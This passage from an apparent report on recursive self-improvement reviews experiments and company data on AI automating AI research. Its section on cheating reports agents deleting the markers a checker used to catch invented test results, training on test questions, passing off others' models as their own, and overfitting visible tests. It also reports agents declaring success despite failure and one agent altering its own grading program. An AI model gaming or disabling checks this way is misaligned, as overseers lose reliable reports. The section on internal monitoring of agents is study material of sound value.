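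Despite the paper's title, the main run wasn't fully recursive. Weco's human-designed outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites and never changed. Each accepted rewrite became the code that this agent edited next, but none of the improved agents did any of the editing.

### Whether a better agent makes better changes

Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the full Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the original agent made every change. Both started at 20% on SWE-bench and 14% on a 50-task sample of Polyglot.

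| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Improved agents make the changes | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive (always builds on the latest working agent) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, compared with 19 when the original agent made all the changes. The improved agents also produced broken agents less often. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made the changes. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was repeatable.

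This is probably the best experimental evidence that self-improvement can compound, but it doesn't show acceleration. Gains came early and then tapered off when the original agent made the changes, but continued for longer when improved agents made them. Such compounding could still be too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements, as in the fizzling case of the growth models.

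Srikanth and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, which they call the ignition test. They used the best agent from the first 50 steps of their run as the outer agent in three new runs, and the human-designed agent as the outer agent in three others. All six runs started with the same inner agent to improve and lasted 50 steps.

The average final scores were nearly identical: 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the human-designed one took about 40. If this difference held up, it would matter a great deal because it would halve the time per gain, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs per agent too few to tell. More runs would have been too expensive.

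Even a clear win would not have shown whether these systems can improve the underlying model, because in all these experiments the scaffold improves while the model's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite their own training code and produce a new model, but left this out because of the computing it would take.

### Speeding up small training runs

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy gave a coding agent the program that trains a small language model. The agent could change the training code and test each change in a five-minute run. Changes were kept or discarded based solely on how well the model predicted text it hadn't seen. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the training time needed to match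 GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a cut of 11%.

About one in 35 experiments produced an improvement, a rate that would be a poor use of a researcher's time but is acceptable for an agent that runs overnight. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the result is more than routine cleanup. But the agent itself didn't improve. It ran on a large commercial model, and the small model it improved could not have run the agent in its place.

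The NanoGPT speedrun gives a better idea of how agents compare with people. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level as quickly as possible on eight chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. METR (2026) sorted the records by how original their ideas were. Four are credited to an AI agent and a person together, and all four used shallow or moderately deep ideas, such as fusing two steps of a calculation. One agent also found that the code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no one had noticed.

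Shallow ideas still mattered. Together with moderate ones, they made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Most of the progress also came from ideas that already existed. Those taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times for those that contributors invented. An agent that could only find and apply published methods would still have had plenty to do. But the most valuable single idea may be Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights that was invented for the contest and later used to train frontier-scale models.

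METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent records set by people look much like the agents' records. The records also don't show how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents.

In July, METR (2026) ran agents on the contest itself to compare their progress with what people achieve for the same money. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR calls the budget at which people catch up the agent's "expenditure horizon".

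Two frequent contributors told METR that a 1% speed-up takes around 16 hours of work, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR gave six agents the 78th record to improve and spent more than $10,000 in all. The apparent gains from the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random variation in training time and disappeared when METR re-timed their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000.

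At $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, a horizon of $3,000 means people overtake the agent at a speed-up of about 1.2%. METR concludes that agents working alone don't dramatically speed up progress on this problem. Its estimate of human costs is very uncertain. METR also wasted some money by giving each agent constant access to four machines, so experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would have moved the curves but probably wouldn't have raised the largest speed-up an agent could find. Stronger models have come out since then.

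METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples more cheaply than a person, but sending it back doesn't help much because the apples within its reach are gone. If AI agents are limited in this way, a laboratory that ran a million copies would quickly run out of improvements the copies could find, which the standard growth model doesn't allow for.

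The AI developer Prime Intellect saw something similar in about 10,000 runs on another version of the contest. Its agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. They also had trouble managing a long project. Claude Opus kept stopping, and OpenAI's Codex ran without stopping but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

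### Training other models

*PostTrainBench* covers a different stage of AI development. An agent gets a small base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, and has 10 hours on one chip to improve its score on one test. The agent has to find or write the training data, choose a method and run the training. The benchmark pairs each of four base models with each of seven tests, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

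The best agent in *PostTrainBench* (2026) scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. The developers had far more time and computing power, but the agents had the advantage of concentrating on a single test, while the developers' models had to be good at many things at once. That may be why one agent's version of a Google model beat the official one at calling software tools.

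Other groups soon got higher scores by giving the agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several such systems, including one that searches methodically for better training data. Some of the structure comes from people. For example, *TrainExplorer* (2026) notes that AutoTrainess builds human knowledge of training into the agent's tools, so its gains are partly due to people.

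*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* generates large numbers of post-training tasks and records agents' attempts at them, so that developers can train a model to do post-training without an elaborate scaffold. Unlike the scaffold experiments, this changes the weights of the model that does the research. Testing whether the gains compound would require the trained model to train its own successor, and that successor to train the next, for several rounds.

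Two experiments on AI safety produced more impressive results. Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. People may one day face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent a week refining known methods and reached 23%. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost around $18,000.

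The agents' best method worked very well for particular small models and data. It carried over well to new mathematics problems but only about half as well to programming, and it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reported that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the failures were "well-characterized", meaning that people had already identified each one and worked out how to measure it. Those steps account for much of the difficulty of safety research.

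### Cheating on the score

All these loops keep whatever raises a score, so they also reward ways of raising it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. When Zelikman and colleagues first ran the Self-Taught Optimizer, one program returned its answers in a format they hadn't expected, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. When they didn't strictly enforce limits on computing, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the loop selected them. On *PostTrainBench*, some agents trained on the test questions, or downloaded the official post-trained model and passed it off as their own.

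The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an especially clear case when Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing test results. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests, and reported results, when it had run nothing. The scoring code detected these inventions by looking for hidden markers that the agent's software recorded whenever the agent actually used a tool. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that recorded the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The false reports continued, but the scoring code could no longer detect them. Another line of agents made progress without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2.

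This kind of cheating is more dangerous in a loop than in a single experiment, because each round builds on the last. If an agent that has disabled a check becomes the parent of the next generation, its descendants inherit the disabled check.

Reward hacking is also common. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up kernels and solve optimisation problems. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second set. In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the others, the score improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. This share grew as the number of steps the agents took rose from 10 to 100. Some of these agents may not have exploited a flaw deliberately, since a program can fit the visible tests too closely by accident. Either way, a self-improving loop keeps a change that doesn't help.

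A hidden test is the obvious way to catch changes that improve only the score on the visible test. In AIDE², about a quarter of the rejected rewrites beat the current best agent on the visible test and failed only on the hidden one. Without the hidden test, the loop would have accepted many changes that did nothing or made the agent worse.

Srikanth and colleagues also found that, by one measure, their agents did less reward hacking as they improved. They asked each agent to write faster kernels. They then put those kernels into real training programs and counted a kernel as reward hacking if it crashed there or lost more than half its speed advantage. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although the loop had never selected for this. The human-designed agent's rate was 39%, but with only 38 test cases, the difference between it and the final agent is about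 three kernels. The fall from 55% is larger and more convincing, but the measure also counts kernels that failed without any cheating.

The final agent had also repaired a faulty scoring program that crashed on every test case if any one failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a welcome surprise, because the agent fixed the scoring instead of exploiting it. But it also means the agent could alter the program that graded it, which a well-designed experiment would prevent.

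### Training on one's own output

Errors can also build up from one generation to the next in loops that change a model's weights, because many of these loops train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

When each new model learns from text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and each model learns only from 1,000 words that the previous model wrote. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the first sample, and once it is missing, no later model can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. Common words take over its share, so the text becomes steadily less varied. Each model also makes some mistakes, which its successor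 learns as if they were facts.

Shumailov and colleagues saw this happen in a small language model. They trained each generation on the previous one's output, starting from Wikipedia articles. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was much smaller.

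Later work found that collapse depends on discarding the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared training each generation only on new data with training it on the old and new data together. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error each time, so after ten generations the error is ten times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, each generation adds so much less error than the last that the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern.

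Checking the output helps too. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that removing bad examples could prevent collapse even when the check made mistakes. A check adds information the model didn't have. If a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a program keeps the five correct ones, the model trains on better text than it usually writes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works in much the same way, which is one reason it has produced large gains when training on unchecked output would have caused decline.

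So model collapse is a barrier only to recursive self-improvement loops that have neither fresh data nor a reliable way to check their output. But much of AI research has no check as dependable as those for mathematics and code.

### Research without a clear score

The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, is meant to automate a whole machine-learning research project. It generates an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. Its creators submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored well enough for acceptance, and the creators withdrew it as planned.

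This shows that an AI can produce a passable paper from start to finish. But workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and people chose which three papers to submit. Nothing in the process made the next version of The AI Scientist better, so this is automated research but not recursive self-improvement.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) described in more detail what goes wrong, in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*. They tried four times to take an idea to a finished paper with a team of six AI agents, and three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. When a method proved hard to implement, the agents tended to drift towards a simpler one than planned. The agents also announced success when the results plainly showed failure, and lost track of earlier decisions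 as projects went on. Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, but they revealed faults that a single final score would not show.

"Shadow evaluations" are another way to test AI on open-ended research. Researchers give an AI a question from their own unpublished work and then judge its attempt. The AI can't have seen the answer in its training text, which is a constant worry with public problems such as the NanoGPT contest. The researchers also know the question better than any outside reviewer, but they may prefer attempts that resemble their own.

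A loop without an outside score would need an AI that could judge research for itself. Yang, interviewed in Der Spiegel (2026), argues that current AI isn't good enough at this, so an open-ended loop might stop after its first round. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² kept improving for dozens of rounds, but people had supplied the tests for both.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgement by having models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had improved enormously at mathematics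 and programming that year, so judgement about research doesn't seem to improve automatically along with those skills.

However, the test measures only agreement with experts, who can be poor judges of untested ideas, as the Stanford study found. A model that disagreed with the experts on *TASTE* might sometimes have picked the proposal that would have worked. To find out, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair, which would cost far more than asking for opinions.

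## Evidence from inside AI companies

Outside researchers can rarely afford to test AI on frontier research, but the leading AI companies use it for that work every day. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how much work their models do. Most of these count activity, such as code written or tasks completed. The measure that matters for recursive self-improvement is how much sooner better models arrive, which is much harder to determine.

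Anthropic published the first five results below in June, in *When AI builds itself*, and the last in September.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Baseline (2024) | 8 times the baseline (second quarter of 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
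| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Better next step than a researcher who was about to go off course | 51% of cases (November 2025) | 64% of cases (April 2026) |
| Research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

### Counting code

Claude's share of Anthropic's code depends on whether the company counts only merged code, which engineers have accepted into its shared codebase. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated earlier that AI wrote about half of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was of any use, including scripts run only once.

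The first two rows of the table are not quite consistent. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much as they used to merge in total. Engineers are presumably not writing more code by hand than before, and one told colleagues of having written none for five months, so the 80% figure is probably too low. Anthropic acknowledges that its method misses some of Claude's code and that part of the other 20% comes from other automatic tools.

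The eightfold rise, on the other hand, is probably too high as a measure of productivity. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. AI may write longer code for the same job, and it also makes low-priority work quick enough to be worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of work.

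The increase is smaller when measured in finished changes instead of lines of code. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reports a 67% rise in the number of pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review) that each engineer merged per day. That figure is from an earlier period, so later improvements in the models may explain much of the gap between the two measures.

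### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced on the same projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

In a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

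They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, the fourfold gain they reported was really about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether people make as large an error with much better tools and a different kind of work, but the error is large enough that the poll alone is weak evidence.

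METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Both figures probably underestimate the speedup, because some developers wouldn't take part if they might have to work without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks where they most wanted it. Their reluctance suggests that AI had become useful to them, but it also made the best available method of measuring that usefulness less reliable.

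METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, because of the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic framed them.

### From more code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how much a researcher's total output would rise with eight times as much code. A simple version of the calculation multiplies the amount of code by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of the share of time it used to take. Eight times as much code then raises output 2.8-fold (the square root of 8) if coding used to take half the researcher's time, and doubles it (the cube root of 8) if coding took a third.

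In all of the several models Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. This result depends on the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If eight times as many lines contain only four times as much useful code, the gains in the simple version fall to 2.0 and 1.6. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

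Anthropic's own estimate for research as a whole is lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. (The year-on-year doubling that METR found also includes the effect of extra chips and staff.)

This estimate is compatible with the staff poll. Suppose AI lets each researcher do the work of four. If labour and experimental compute count equally towards research effort, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, quadrupling labour with the same compute doubles that effort. With the λ of 0.6 used earlier to account for duplicated work, progress speeds up by only 52%. Researchers could therefore be right about their own work even if the laboratory's overall progress sped up much less than fourfold.

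Anthropic has already run into other limits. People can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, much as Weitzman's model of recombining ideas predicts.

### Tests of speed and judgement

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and the result must pass the same checks as the original. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

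The size of that gain depends on how slow the original program was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. When METR tested agents on the heavily optimised NanoGPT code, the best ones found only small improvements. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model starts from the same code. It shows that models became far better within a year at optimising code towards a fixed goal.

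The success rates in the table come from a Claude model that judges whether Claude clearly completed each task without needing correction. The tasks come from real work, which is an advantage over an artificial test. But the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, and the rates change when engineers give Claude different tasks.

Choosing what to do next is closer to the judgement that AI still seems to lack. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did.

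Mythos Preview's 64% overstates how often it would beat the researcher overall, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher went wrong. In 127 other cases where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the researcher went wrong in one decision in ten and made strong moves in the rest, a model with these two success rates would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. Its suggestions could still be valuable, but only if someone could tell in advance which ones to follow. The improvement from 51% to 64% is the more useful finding, although the judge was also a Claude model.

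### The work that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how far it had automated its research and development. It borrowed the scale from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty tasks involved in making frontier AI and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the main levels:

- At level 0, AI plays no part.
- At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction.
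- At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI works fully autonomously.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal documents to judge the levels. In August, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and 26% was at level 4. None was at level 5, where an AI would find a problem, choose a solution, and develop, test and deploy it without human involvement.

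An index of this kind can jump even when the underlying change is modest. Suppose AI does 70% of the work on every task, and a task counts as led by AI once AI does 80% of it. If a new model raises AI's share to 81% on every task, the index rises from zero to 100%, while the human share falls only from 30% to 19%.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

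Anthropic disclosed that around 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks, and people look at around 50 of them. So although a person supervises each task that Claude leads, software does nearly all the checking of individual actions.

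### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, as The Information reported at the time, OpenAI set itself the goals of building AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

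OpenAI made this judgement from its own measurements, and the definition allows a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates rose between January and July, but OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 75%, although the true rate could be from 60% to 80%.

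By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked. But agents may spend some of their running time waiting for an experiment or repeating what another agent has already tried, so an hour of it isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work.

The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $156,000 a year at five days a week. Willison (2026) notes that the figure was around $150 in June and suspects it rose because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers may have found a better model worth using much more, and recursive self-improvement requires that kind of feedback. But spending would also rise if the new model cost more for the same amount of work.

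OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produce into types of work, using Epoch AI's list. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every type had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text. This is weak evidence about planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for the next one takes thousands of lines. For the same reason, OpenAI's finding that its coding tool Codex produces 99.8% of the company's AI-generated text doesn't show that Codex does almost all of the company's work.

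OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. This evidence is more modest but may be more convincing, because nobody was trying to make these numbers look good. OpenAI also doesn't know of any other human-run channel that took over the questions, so the drop is good evidence that agents have removed one source of delay.

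Experiments per active researcher also reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. The company had many more chips by then, so agents can't explain all of the increase. An episode in August suggests that its researchers can always use more compute. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the compute allocated to them fell by 59.2% in a week, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models.

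In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, based on internal results that the essay doesn't describe. Pachocki also argues that researchers largely discover new algorithms in the course of building larger computers, and that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If that is right, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would find it harder to speed up its progress, however many AI systems it had doing research. Pachocki adds that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others. Company measurements may therefore mostly cover the abilities that are improving fastest.

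### Google and xAI

Google DeepMind's figures for AlphaEvolve, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, are smaller but more direct. They measure effects on the systems that make AI, so they don't depend on a guess about how useful a line of code is. But they cover only a few projects and can't be added up to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research overall.

Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", and that people were gradually becoming less involved. According to the Los Angeles Times, he thought the process might be fully automated by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. He gave no measurements to support this.

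### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Leading AI companies have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it makes possible a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's policy in 2025 included a threshold at which AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

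A fivefold speed-up is far above the gain Anthropic reported in August, which was less than twofold. A company would also know that it had reached this threshold only after months of very fast progress. Thresholds based on full automation can also give warning too late. METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

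Outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the company hadn't published, including its tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR could send Anthropic questions and see a draft of an internal review, but the public had to rely on summaries.

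Anthropic briefly acted as though its models could speed up rivals' research. In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" as a reason to make Claude less effective at helping others build frontier language models. Users wouldn't have known when this was happening. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but dropped it after researchers objected.

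### What companies don't disclose

Companies have become less open about some of the information that would help outsiders interpret these figures. *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (News, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent, with developers disclosing little about how they train them.

In October, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research companies have automated, how much compute they devote to experiments directed by AI, or how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI proposed. The September figures partly cover the first of these. But Anthropic rates tasks while OpenAI counts text and running time, so readers can't use the figures to tell which company has automated more.

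IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that companies publish information on trends in automated research and that Congress require them to be transparent about how they manage the risks. OpenAI agrees that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'.

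The source of improvements is perhaps the most informative of the three. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year because people's ideas multiply it by 2.5 and AI's ideas multiply it by 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, AI's ideas account for about 17% of the gain. A company could estimate this share by recording who proposed each change and measuring how much training compute it saved. Many changes would be hard to classify, for instance if a person suggested the topic, an agent found the method and another person realised that it would work in a larger model.

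A controlled comparison would avoid that problem. A company could randomly assign half of a set of similar projects to its newest model and half to last year's, give both halves the same chips and staff time, and compare the resulting improvements. Staff might resent using the older model, as developers in METR's study resented working without AI, but the company would directly measure how much a better AI speeds up the search for the next improvement.

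## Estimates of whether the gains compound

Without controlled comparisons of that kind, researchers have to use historical data to estimate how strong the feedback is. They divide the rate at which a field's results improved by the rate at which its research effort grew. This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. If r is above 1 and labour is the only limit, progress at a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would keep speeding up.

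### Chips, crops and medicine

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research effort in chips, crops and medicine had to grow substantially to maintain the same rate of progress.

Ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. For chips, r was around 5 between 1971 and 2014. Suppose crop yields grow by 2% a year and research effort grows by 5%. Then r is 2/5, or 0.4, and the field couldn't sustain its own progress even if every gain in yield produced an equal gain in research effort.

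These figures don't apply directly to an AI laboratory. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, and that r is lower if only labour grows. A fully automated AI workforce would also grow 100-fold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

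### Returns to software research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) sets out ways to estimate r for software. According to Whitfill and Wu's summary, the results showed that returns high enough for an explosion were possible, but the evidence was imperfect and varied from field to field. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) argues that software progress alone could plausibly make AI improve faster and faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that software progress would not accelerate with a constant human workforce, so any acceleration would have to come from a growing supply of AI labour.

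Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing, and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast each field's algorithms had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, while the ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, fall on both sides of it.

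Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a network, which owe a lot to computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves that work out, but adding all vision papers would include much irrelevant research. The measure of results is also poor, because Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field and had to assume that software improved at a constant rate.

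Ho and Whitfill had too little data to reliably separate λ, which accounts for duplicated work, from β, which measures how much harder ideas get to find. Averaged over the three fields, their central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable than either estimate alone.

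However, the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them as well as the ratio. Chan and colleagues use a difference of 0.39 and assume that algorithmic efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the difference would be 0.17, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months.

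Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds because they estimated that it made up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending. By that weighting, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96.

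A fixed stock of chips would lower all these figures, because AI researchers would add labour to the research effort but not experimental compute. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, r falls to a third of its value. The central estimates from paper counts drop to between 0.4 and 0.6, and even the top of the range for language models is barely above 1. Chan and colleagues assume no such bottleneck in their 17-month figure.

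They list other possible errors in both directions. Training compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on extra chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out post-training and scaffolds, and one brilliant AI researcher might achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. Either would make the true r higher than estimated. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the efficiency of inference.

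### How fast algorithms improve

Much of the disagreement about r comes from differing estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The familiar figure of threefold a year mainly covers pretraining up to 2023. For the whole process, including post-training, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold by Parker Whitfill and others, and a tenfold estimate by Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in 2026. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months equals about 6.3-fold a year.

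The last column of the table gives the r that each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
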